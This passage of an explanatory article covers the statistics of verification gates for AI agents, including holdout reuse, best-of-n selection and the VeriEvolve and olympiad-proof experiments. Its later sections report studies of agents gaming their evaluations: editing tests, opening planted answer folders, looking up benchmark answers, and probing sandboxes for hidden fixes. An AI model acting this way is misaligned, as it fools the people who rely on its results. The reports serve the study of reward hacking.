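Adaptation pushes the risk the other way. An agent that revises its work after each rejection doesn't draw a fresh candidate every time. It keeps what seemed to work, so its wrong candidates increasingly resemble ones the gate would pass. If e_i is the chance of a false acceptance on attempt i, given everything the agent has learned so far, the chance of at least one becomes

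1 − (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) … (1 − e_n)

Suppose e_i starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per attempt. After 50 wrong attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 83 percent, compared with 39 percent if e_i had stayed at 1 percent.

Good feedback raises p as well, and the search benefits if p rises fast enough. The date function's failure reports helped the agent fix a real fault, but they also led it to a rule that fitted twenty cases and was wrong for the year 2100. Even guidance from a separate set of tests raises e somewhat, because the wrong candidates that reach the gate have already passed similar checks.

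### Picking the highest score

Many systems generate n candidates and submit the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Developers do much the same when they keep the best-scoring of several training runs. With more candidates, the winner has a higher score, so the method depends on the verifier's accuracy among the highest scores.

Suppose 30 percent of candidates are correct and score 8 out of 10, and 69 percent are wrong and score 3. The remaining 1 percent are wrong but score 10 because of a gap in the check. Best-of-n submits a correct candidate if the batch contains no 10 and at least one 8, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.69^n. This probability rises from 30 percent with one candidate to 88 percent with ten, then falls to 37 percent with 100 and 5 percent with 300. The chosen candidate's score keeps rising while its real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

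Iyengar proves that, as n grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates in the highest score band. That share can be higher or lower than the average among accepted candidates. Choosing the candidate scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines several verifiers, gave 86 to 93 percent accuracy on MATH-500, against about 81 percent when LLM judges did the selecting. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43 percent, worse than a single judge call. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites related theory in which best-of-n may stop improving as n grows if the generator rarely produces good candidates. In that theory, a modified method that accepts or rejects candidates individually avoids this problem.

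### What the gate's answers reveal

How much a gate's answers reveal about its held-out tests depends on how many different candidates they could lead the agent to submit.

Suppose an agent may make 1,000 attempts, learns only that each has failed, and stops at the first acceptance. If its random choices are fixed in advance, so is its list of candidates: the second is whatever it would submit after one rejection, the third is whatever it would submit after two, and so on. The hidden tests determine only where on this list the agent stops. They are therefore run on at most 1,000 candidates, none of which the agent has fitted to them.

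The agent can use any amount of guidance from visible tests, compiler errors or LLM judges without lengthening the list, provided the guidance doesn't depend on the hidden cases. The statistical argument for separating the two signals is that guidance can be rich because the gate reveals almost no information.

If the agent keeps submitting candidates after an acceptance and gets a yes or no each time, the list of possible candidates becomes a tree. There are two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and 2^1000 − 1 possible candidates in total over 1,000 attempts. The tree grows much faster with detailed reports. A report that gives a separate pass or fail for each of ten held-out tests can take 1,024 forms, so there are over a million possible third candidates.

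*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule. If everything an analyst has learned from a dataset fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories. If the next step would be misled with probability at most β after any one fixed history, the overall probability is at most 2^k × β.

### A calculation for 1,000 held-out cases

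Suppose the gate has 1,000 held-out cases, drawn independently from the inputs the program will meet in use. Take one candidate chosen without knowledge of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its pass rate on these cases differs from its true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2,000ε²). The *union bound* extends this to many candidates, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. For k possible candidates, the limit is

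2k × exp(−2,000ε²)

Setting this to 5 percent and solving for ε gives the largest error to expect with 95 percent confidence:

| How the search uses the gate | Possible candidates | Error in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One submission at the very end | 1 | 4 points |
| Up to 1,000 attempts, stopping at the first acceptance | 1,000 | 7 points |
| Up to 1,000 attempts, stopping at the sixth acceptance | about 10^15 | 14 points |
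| 1,000 attempts with a yes or no each time | about 10^301 | 59 points |

The first row covers systems that use their held-out tests only once. Going from one attempt to 1,000 raises the error by just three points if the agent stops at the first acceptance. If the gate returned a separate result for each of the 1,000 cases, the error would reach 59 points by the second attempt, making the guarantee almost useless. These are worst-case limits, and the error will usually be far smaller if the agent isn't trying to fit the hidden cases.

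Requiring a perfect score gives a stronger result. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs has a 0.004 percent chance of passing 1,000 independent cases. Even with 1,000 such programs on the list, the chance that any of them passes is below 5 percent. The operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that an accepted program fails on less than 1 percent of inputs.

Real test suites rarely meet the assumptions. Most are too small. With ten held-out tests, the error in the second row grows from 7 points to 73. Programmers also write tests for behaviour they have thought of instead of drawing them at random, and they often write several for the same feature, so fifty tests may contain much less information than fifty independent cases. For most programs, no one can draw a random sample of future uses.

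Even a suite that met every assumption would only control the average failure rate, and a rare failure may matter a great deal. The faulty date function wrongly accepts 29 February in three years of every 400. A tester who knew the leap-year rule could find the fault with one test, but 1,000 combinations of day, month and year picked at random from the 400-year cycle would miss it about 98 percent of the time.

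### Reusing held-out data

Statisticians worked on this problem before agents existed. Analysts often test an idea on held-out data, change it in response to the result, and test it again on the same data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of how to do this safely, and Dwork and colleagues used the theory to build a *reusable holdout* with an algorithm called Thresholdout.

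Thresholdout compares a candidate's average result on the visible data with its average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a small, slightly randomised threshold, it returns the visible average, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The noise ensures that no single held-out case has much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy.

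With Thresholdout, an agent would learn about the hidden tests only when the visible ones had become misleading. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few of them use up budget. But by the constants in the theorem, guaranteeing answers to 1,000 questions to within 10 points at 95 percent confidence, with a budget of one, takes about 1.7 million held-out cases. A gate that only rejects until it accepts needs far fewer cases because it answers a much simpler question.

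*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine-learning competition leaderboards, where contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Its method publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a contestant can see at most about a hundred improvements, however many entries they submit. This keeps the number of submission sequences that the feedback can produce small.

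With k submissions and n hidden cases, the Ladder's worst-case error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions can produce ten times the error. Blum and Hardt simulated a contestant who exploited the scores of a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard showed strong improvement, although the final submission was no better than chance on fresh data. The Ladder showed only a small bias.

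Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a competition hosted on Kaggle. The Ladder hardly changed the rankings, so honest contestants lost little. But the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting there either. They suggest this is because contestants who use the scores only to check for a clear improvement are already following the Ladder's rule. An automated search that responds to every small change in score does not follow that rule.

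The protection weakens when several searchers share what they learn. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Ten cooperating agents submitting to the same gate from separate accounts would pose the same problem.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

None of these methods can determine whether a particular candidate is good enough to accept when the check is only a rough proxy for correctness. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) provides a rule for this case. In each round of its model, a generator proposes a candidate and a lightweight verifier returns a score and feedback. A more resource-intensive check could establish whether the candidate is correct, but nobody runs it during the search. The generator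 may adapt to the feedback in any way, but the method requires a collection of past runs in which someone applied the resource-intensive check to every round.

The rule relies on *e-values*, which have nothing to do with the error rate e. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the candidate is wrong. A wrong candidate therefore reaches 20 or more at most one time in twenty, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is correct. The method computes one for each round as a bet:

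1. It takes the scores of the N candidates that were wrong in the same round of past runs, and adds the new candidate's score.
2. For each score, it estimates how many times more common such a score is among correct candidates than among wrong ones.
3. It divides a stake of 1 among the N + 1 scores in proportion to those estimates. The e-value is N + 1 times the stake on the new candidate.

If the new candidate is wrong, its score is another draw from the same pool. The bet then puts at most 1/(N + 1) on it on average, so the average e-value is at most 1. A poor estimate in step 2 makes the method worse at recognising good candidates but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

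The operator chooses a tolerated error α and divides it among the rounds, giving round t a share γ_t. To accept a single candidate, the rule requires an e-value of at least 1/(αγ_t). With α = 10 percent and equal shares over 30 rounds, this threshold is 300. A wrong candidate reaches it with probability at most 1/300 in each round, so the total risk over 30 rounds is at most 10 percent. This bound holds however strongly the rounds depend on one another. If k candidates qualify together, the threshold for each falls to 1/(αγ_t k).

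The e-value cannot exceed N + 1, so with 199 past runs no single candidate could reach a threshold of 300. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can lower the thresholds while keeping the error below α. If no lowered threshold keeps the error below α, the rule accepts nothing.

The guarantee covers the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong. This rate stays at or below α no matter when the operator stops, up to a chosen number of acceptances. When a run can accept only one candidate, the rate is the chance that the run accepts a wrong one. Runs that accept nothing count as having no error, so if only one run in five accepts anything, a 10 percent limit allows half of the accepted candidates to be wrong. The earlier figure of 34 percent counted only runs that accepted something.

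In a synthetic test, the verifier gradually shifted its rewards from the correct target to a neighbouring wrong one over 50 rounds. With α = 10 percent, the calibrated rule had an average error of 8.2 percent. The more realistic test used two protein-design generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, to build a supporting structure around a fixed protein fragment. Each run lasted 30 rounds with eight designs per round, and after the first round, half the designs started from an intermediate state of the previous winner. A lightweight pipeline proposed amino-acid sequences for each design, predicted how they would fold, and scored the match. The more compute-intensive check used AlphaFold 3, a stronger structure predictor.

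The researchers labelled 300 runs for each generator. They held out one run at a time and used 199 of the others to compute e-values and 100 to calibrate the thresholds. They tried error limits from 5 to 20 percent and stopped after 1, 5 or 10 acceptances. Loosening the limit led to more returned designs and more errors, while allowing more acceptances hardly changed the error rate.

The experiment shows that the method can work with a real adaptive search, but the conditions were favourable. All 300 runs came from variations on ten design tasks, so each held-out run closely resembled some of the labelled ones. AlphaFold 3 only predicts structures, so agreement with it does not prove that a protein would fold that way in a laboratory.

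The main obstacle for coding agents is getting enough labeled past runs. The protein experiment needed 9,000 expensive evaluations per generator, one for the winner of each round. For software, the equivalent might be a careful human review of every patch in hundreds of runs. The new run must also come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that real data often violates this condition. A new model, a different kind of task or a change to the verifier can break it, and the operator would then have to collect and label new runs before relying on the guarantee again.

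## Experiments with separate signals for search and acceptance

An agent has to guide its search with something other than the gate's hidden tests. An agent repairing the date function could write its own tests from the bug report. If a user complains that the function refuses 29 February 2024, the agent writes a test that expects that date to be accepted and runs it on the unrepaired code. A test that passes there has not reproduced the fault, so the agent discards it. The agent then revises the function until the remaining tests pass, and submits the result to the gate once.

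Information flows one way, from the bug report to the agent's tests, then to the repair, and finally to the gate. The weakness is that the agent's tests cover only what the report mentions. A rule that makes every fourth year a leap year would pass them all, and only the gate could catch that it wrongly makes 2100 a leap year.

### An evaluator built for the search

Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, applied the same idea to agents that reorganise files and edit databases. Systems that evolve programs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, start with an objective that a computer can calculate. Office-style tasks rarely come with one. The researchers used MCPMark, a benchmark on which experts spent several hours per task writing the task and its verifier. They kept those verifiers out of the search and had a model write substitutes:

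1. Claude reads the instruction and the starting files, and describes possible end states. Some are correct, some are wrong, and some of the wrong ones are near misses. Ordinary software then creates the files.
2. Claude writes an evaluator, a program that inspects an end state, and revises it until it accepts at least 90 percent of the correct examples and rejects at least 80 percent of the near misses. The evaluator then stays fixed during the search.
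3. An agent attempts the task. The evaluator returns a pass or fail, a partial score and the checks that failed. Claude uses these to write alternative prompts for planning, execution and other stages of the work, and the agent tries again for up to 15 rounds.
4. After the search ends, MCPMark's own verifier checks the result. No model sees its code or its verdict.

On 30 file-handling tasks, the evaluators agreed with the external verifier about all 141 example states. This was an easy test because Claude had written both the examples and the evaluators. They agreed on 113 of the 122 distinct end states that agents later produced. The evaluators passed 3 of 75 wrong states and failed 6 of 47 correct ones. These states were the evaluators' top choices from each round, so the error rates might differ on a random sample.

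The search considerably helped GLM-5.2, the weaker of two agents. Its correct results rose from 6 of the 30 tasks in the first round to 18 at the end, while Claude's rose from 27 to 30. The evaluators accepted 21 of GLM's final results, of which three were wrong. Only one of those three errors came from the extended search, among the 13 tasks that GLM passed only after the first round.

The baseline makes it hard to say how much the guidance contributed. GLM had five attempts per task in the first round and up to 75 in the whole search. Li and colleagues did not compare this search with one that spent the same budget on plain retries, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. They also ran each condition only once.

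Results were poorer on 21 tasks in PostgreSQL, a database system. Claude built evaluators for 18 of them, and 15 agreed with the external verifier often enough to be used in the search. Both agents solved the same three tasks and failed the other 12. Every result the evaluators accepted was correct, so the difficulty was finding good candidates.

### How external verdicts get back in

The models never see the external verdicts, but the researchers use them to make three decisions between runs. Each decision could leak information about the verdicts into the search.

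The external verifier's verdicts first determine which evaluators enter the search. Each evaluator must agree with them on at least 85 percent of its example states. All 30 file-handling evaluators met this standard, so the rule did not affect those results, but it excluded three PostgreSQL evaluators. The result of three solved tasks out of fifteen therefore applies only to tasks with evaluators already known to be fairly accurate.

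The verdicts also determine which evaluators get repaired. If an evaluator accepts a result from GLM that the external verifier rejects, software compares that result with Claude's result for the same task. Claude turns any differences that matter under the instruction into new pairs of examples and revises the evaluator to tell the examples in each pair apart without changing its earlier verdicts. GLM then searches again under the new evaluator.

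In one task, the agent had to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder file in each empty directory. The evaluator checked only five of the eight directories that needed one, and GLM's accepted result lacked the other three placeholders. A three-line revision to the evaluator added the missing checks, and GLM's next accepted result also passed the external verifier.

This repair does let information from the external verifier back into the search. The models receive no verdict, but the repair begins only after the verifier has failed a result, so its start reveals the verdict. That is only one bit per task, but it shows that some difference between the two results matters. What Claude works out from that difference then reaches the search through the revised evaluator.

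The third decision is whether Claude's result can serve as the reference for a repair. The external verifier again returns only a pass or fail, but after a pass, the repair can work from a complete solution. On the file-handling tasks, all 30 of Claude's final results passed, so this check excluded none. Across all the environments, evaluators accepted 36 of Claude's results, one of which was wrong. Without the external check, an evaluator could learn a false rule from such a result.

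This feedback did not affect the rise from 6 to 18 correct results, because the rise came before any repair and all 30 evaluators had been admitted. GLM's later success on the directory task did depend on the external verifier, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They looked back at their data for a substitute for the verifier. Flagging every accepted GLM result that differed from Claude's would have caught all three false acceptances, but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results.

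Their isolation was also uneven. Software restricted Claude to an approved packet of information during repairs, but when Claude built the original evaluators in interactive sessions, only the researchers' procedures kept it from seeing the external verifier's contents.

### Why a false acceptance costs more than a false rejection

The file-handling runs contain both kinds of error. On two tasks, the evaluator accepted a wrong result from GLM in the first round, and the search stopped with most of its budget unused. On three others, it rejected correct first-round results from Claude, and each search continued until the evaluator accepted a correct result.

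In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) designed an acceptance rule around this difference. Their system uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models to write proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary mathematical prose, which no proof kernel can check. Three versions of the model write the proofs: the general release, a specialist trained on worked examples (the supervised specialist), and a specialist trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts (the reinforcement specialist).

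The three models produce 384 proofs of a problem in the first round. Each of the two specialists then judges every proof eight times, giving a score of 1, 0.5 or 0 and a written critique. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it a 1. Otherwise it takes up to 16 of the highest-scoring proofs, sends each back to the three models with up to eight critiques, and collects 192 revised proofs for the next round. The search lasts at most eight rounds. The same judgments guide the search and decide acceptance, but the rule for acceptance is much stricter.

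A false acceptance ends the search for that problem, and no later stage writes new proofs. A false rejection usually only delays success, because the proof keeps its high average score and will probably be chosen for revision. The system can also submit it at the end if the panel accepts nothing.

To test the rule, the researchers took 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems. They counted a proof as correct if a jury of three other models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave it full marks. The sample contained all 25 accepted proofs and 275 others, chosen to include many difficult, high-scoring ones. The published error rates imply these counts:

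| Judges and rule | Correct proofs accepted, of 123 | Wrong proofs accepted, of 177 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 |
| Reinforcement specialist, 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 |
| Supervised specialist, 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 |
| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 |

The unanimous rule used in the competition accepted 1.1 percent of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. Allowing two dissenting judgments would have accepted 27 more correct proofs and 28 more wrong ones. The sample has a higher proportion of difficult proofs than the full pool, so these figures are useful for comparing rules but not for estimating their error rates in ordinary use.

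The second specialist improved the gate because it made different mistakes from the supervised specialist. It rejected six of the eight wrong proofs that the supervised specialist had accepted, while the general model rejected only two of them. When the general model was added to the panel of specialists, the panel rejected two more proofs, both of which were correct.

The three models gave two flawed proofs full scores in all 24 judgments. The jury took one point off the first for a minor omission. It gave the second no points because the proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer. More votes from these models would probably not have helped in either case.

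A gate that rejects four correct proofs in five can still work well if the search produces many correct ones. If the rejections were independent, at least one of ten correct proofs would pass 87 percent of the time. The chance is probably lower, because proofs of the same problem tend to share features that lead the judges to reject them. Even so, the system accepted a proof for 25 of the 30 practice problems.

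Human graders provided a better check at the 2026 olympiad. The system's panel accepted proofs for four of the six problems, and the graders gave all four full marks. The panel accepted none for the other two, so the system submitted its highest-ranked proof for each, and these earned one point apiece. The total was 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Four acceptances are too few to establish an error rate, but the result supports the strict rule.

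The human grades also show that the independent jury, which supplied the correct answers for the audit, can share the search panel's mistakes. Both the panel and the jury put the total at about 32 points, and the whole difference from the human total came from the two problems without an accepted proof.

The case for strict acceptance depends on the system keeping rejected work and having time to continue searching. Moshkov and colleagues tried filtering candidates early, but aggressive filtering sometimes discarded ones that later led to correct proofs. Longer searches also use more tokens (the units of text a model writes). The two olympiad problems without an accepted proof accounted for about 1.3 billion of the 2.3 billion tokens generated in the run.

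Submitting the best rejected proof makes sense in an olympiad, where a wrong answer is not penalized, but submitting a rejected software patch would defeat the purpose of the gate.

### A judge that cannot overrule the evidence

When no panel is reliable enough to decide acceptance, an operator can still use a judge's opinion within limits set by other evidence. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested this without a search loop in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*. They compared ways of choosing from a fixed pool of answers that small language models had produced for each question.

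For questions about documents, the rule chooses among three answers: the most common one in the pool, the one an LLM judge prefers, and a newly derived "repair". It checks whether each appears word for word in the retrieved documents. By default, it selects the most common answer. The judge's choice replaces that answer only if the documents contain the judge's choice and not the most common answer. The rule selects the repair only if the documents contain the repair and neither of the other two.

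The documents limit which answers can be chosen, and the judge's scores affect only the choice among those answers. A fluent but unsupported answer therefore cannot be accepted over the most common one, however highly the judge scores it.

The researchers used 500 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. They scored HotpotQA answers by exact match with the expected answer.

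| Method of choosing | GSM8K correct | HotpotQA correct |
|---|---|---|
| First answer in the pool | 55.4% | 15.3% |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% |
| Judge alone | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| Evidence rule | 58.2% | 17.3% |

The evidence rule beat the judge by seven questions on GSM8K and five on HotpotQA. Neither difference was significant in an exact test (p = 0.14 and 0.06). On another 30 HotpotQA questions, the judge alone chose the correct answer three times, while taking the most common answer was correct six times. This shows that an unrestricted judge can do harm, but the sample is tiny.

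Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to the limits on what the judge may overrule. The comparison does not isolate that effect, because their rule can return a repair and the other methods cannot. On arithmetic questions, the rule returns a derived and checked answer if it can read one, and otherwise the most common answer, without using the judge's preference. The GSM8K gain is therefore evidence for checking calculations rather than for restricting judges. A fairer test would make the repair available to every method.

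The document check is also crude. A model might answer "Dubai" instead of "Doha" when asked for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup, and the wrong answer would pass if the documents mentioned Dubai for any reason. The check would also reject a correct answer worded differently from the documents. Still, the judge cannot weaken the check by giving a higher score.

When the researchers used evidence in a training reward, the resulting model did no better than one trained by the ordinary method. They scored each reasoning step on seven qualities, including logic and factual support, and capped the score of any step that failed on either of those two. They suspect that combining the qualities into one number lost the distinctions between them.

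### What the search loses

None of these experiments ran the same search with and without the details behind the gate's decisions, so they give only indirect evidence of how much withholding those details harms the search.

In VeriEvolve, withholding the external verifier's verdict appears to have done little harm on the file-handling tasks. GLM doubled and then tripled its successes without any report from that verifier, because the substitute evaluators supplied detailed guidance. Withholding the verdict clearly mattered on three tasks, where the evaluator accepted a wrong result and the search stopped. With repaired evaluators, GLM solved one of these but kept failing the other two, even though the evaluators now checked for the missing requirement. GLM also failed nine tasks on which the evaluators correctly rejected its results, and the external verifier's reports might have helped with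 some of those.

A substitute takes money and compute to build and run. Claude's work on the prompts during GLM's search cost about $31, and GLM used 33 million tokens. Li and colleagues did not record the cost of building the original evaluators, so no one can compare the total cost with the cost of writing verifiers by hand. Repairing an evaluator took less than 1 percent of the tokens in that stage, and most of the rest went to rerunning GLM's search.

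Some tasks have no good substitute signal. For three PostgreSQL tasks, the evaluator could not observe everything that determined success. If the gate also returned no reasons, an agent on such a task would have little information to guide its search.

The olympiad system, by contrast, gave the panel's critiques to the models writing the proofs. On the practice problems, it accepted proofs for 13 problems in the first round and 10 more in the second, when every attempt revised an earlier proof. Fresh attempts seemed to add much less. In a separate comparison with a looser acceptance rule, doubling the reinforcement specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with accepted proofs from 13 to 14. Revision therefore looks valuable, but the models received an earlier proof along with the critiques, so the benefit of the critiques alone is unknown.

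Sharing the critiques may also have made the gate less reliable. The jury gave full marks to all 13 proofs accepted in the first round. The two flawed proofs were accepted later, in the second and sixth rounds. Revision may have fitted the proofs to the panel's preferences, but the problems left for later rounds were also harder, and two errors are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

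A possible compromise would be to have the general model write the critiques and reserve the two specialists for acceptance. The search would still receive reasons, and the specialists would reveal only whether they had accepted a proof. However, the critiques would probably be worse, since the general model accepted nearly a third of the wrong proofs in the audit.

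## Tests of how agents behave towards their tests

In VeriEvolve, the models never saw the external verifier, so those runs can't show what an agent does when it can access its verifier. Evaluators began reporting on this in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw models try to raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code, or by obtaining the answers used for grading. The attempts often succeeded, according to *Background*, a page on cheating in evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent.

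These reports show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. A pass looks the same whether the agent solved the task or bypassed it, so someone has to read the record of the run to tell which happened.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed the ambiguity by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took tasks from two programming benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. For the date function, an altered test might expect the function to accept 29 February 2023, which the specification rules out. A second version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so no ordinary function can pass both.

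The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions told them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. For the tasks taken from SWE-bench, the researchers also discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty fix could pass.

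GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test expectation and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of short, single-file problems with one altered expectation. More capable models generally cheated more, though two newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across the eight models from 80 to 83 percent on the original SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent on the contradictory ones. More submissions help an agent improve its work, but also give it more chances to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

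*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models on 100 of the impossible tasks each, and each model cheated on 78 to 100 percent of them. The prompts and the mix of tasks may differ from those of 2025, so the figures do not prove that cheating has increased, but they give no sign that the problem has gone away.

An impossible task shows what an agent does when it can only cheat or admit failure. Most real tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that can find it has less reason to cheat. The 76 percent figure for GPT-5 therefore does not measure how often it cheated in ordinary work.

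### Cheating in ordinary evaluation runs

For ordinary tasks, the best early evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reviewed records of its own evaluations. Hamin and Edelman summarised the results in late 2025 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They counted a solution as cheating if it exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the evaluators had built it, even if the agent broke no stated rule.

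Language models first read the records, and each rated its confidence, from 1 to 10, that a run contained a given kind of cheating. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking-contest puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
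| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, five models each attempted 498 tasks once, so the two rows represent seven runs out of about 2,490. All the figures are lower bounds because the reviewing models may have missed cases. They also leave out failed attempts, which CAISI found to be much more common. For example, all 14 models it ran on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, and none ever guessed correctly.

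Cheating rates also depend on whether they are calculated over all runs or only successful ones. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites a later audit in which 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4 percent, had used public solutions or overwritten tests. That is over ten times CAISI's figure, but CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, and the audits covered different models. The share of successes is more useful for an acceptance gate because it estimates how much accepted work is false.

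### Planted shortcuts

Reading records after the fact is slow, and the reader can be wrong. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead planted shortcuts and had software record every use of them. They gave language models text games, such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and a small simulated file system. Depending on the game, the file system held the answer, source code with an exploitable bug, or the opponent's instructions, which the model could read or alter.

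The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, with five sequences of three games for each setting. On average, models exploited the bug in 35 percent of sequences, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 percent, opened the answer file in 13 percent and tampered with the opponent's instructions in 4 percent. A model's rate for one shortcut was a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8 percent of sequences and read the opponent's instructions in 34 percent, whereas GPT-5.4 exploited the bug in 28 percent and read the instructions in 3 percent. The bug rates come from only 25 sequences per model, so 8 percent is two sequences, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance alone.

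For most models and games, harder settings led to more use of the shortcuts. In another test, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A model often needed several games to find the answer file, but once it had used the file, it almost always used it again. An operator who lets an agent keep its memory between tasks may therefore see no cheating at first and frequent cheating later.

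*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks. The researchers put a folder in each workspace with the reference solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident, and logged every access. Without added instruction, the five agents opened these files in 23 to 48 percent of runs.

Some of this behaviour is hard to call cheating. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's readme as a notice to keep out, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A gate based only on test results would accept both this candidate and one from an agent that hid having read the tests.

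The log also records access whatever the reason, so an agent that searches every file in its workspace for a word could be logged without trying to cheat. An agent that fooled the grader some other way would count as honest, which is why the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking within these environments. The rates are not a lower bound for everyday work, because few workspaces contain a folder of answers.

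Roth and colleagues ran three benchmarks on the same four models, and the results show that how often a model cheats depends heavily on the opportunity, so no single number describes how prone it is to cheat. The models cheated on most of the impossible tasks but on at most 2 percent of tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

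*CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, spreads its planted opportunities to cheat over ten categories, including mathematical research, office work, coding and visual tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11 percent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent, Gemini and DeepSeek at 75 percent, and Grok at 78 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The benchmark weights all ten categories equally and scores one of them, sycophancy, on a continuous scale, so these figures are not shares of tasks, although IT Brew calls them probabilities of cheating. *CheatBench* cautions that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the planted opportunities.

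### Searching where there is nothing to find

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what agents do when the environment holds no answer. If agents take shortcuts because they stumble on them, removing the shortcuts should stop the behaviour. Gui picked 20 hard tasks with published fixes from three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). He removed every later version of the code from the project's history, blocked the network, and gave the agents read-only access to files. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline.

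Gui sorted the agents' searches into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, an agent looks for the later fix in the project's history or online. At the middle level, it looks for deleted versions in the storage beneath that history. At the highest level, it searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests, or it probes the sandbox's boundary.

All eight models made such searches, on 18 of the 20 tasks between them, and more models tended to search on harder tasks. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched on nine and Kimi K2.7 Code on one. Kimi's one task was a fault in the build system, where Gui accepts that looking at installed packages is part of the job. Claude Opus 4.8's flagged searches were all of installed packages, across all 20 tasks. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and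 that the fix might still be somewhere in the files, and it kept looking.

The study records only whether a pattern appeared in any of three attempts, so it gives no rate per run. Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty, and he did not test OpenAI's models. His classification is also debatable, because the most severe category includes listing the installed system files, which a programmer working on Linux might do for good reasons. Several models also searched for deleted versions, which is much harder to explain as ordinary work. Gui believes that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but his experiment doesn't test that.

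Half of the first accesses to the planted folder came in the first quarter of the run, whereas in the Terminal Bench study Gui saw searches begin after honest work had stalled. Agents most likely found the folder early because it was in the workspace, where they would come across it when looking around at the start.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

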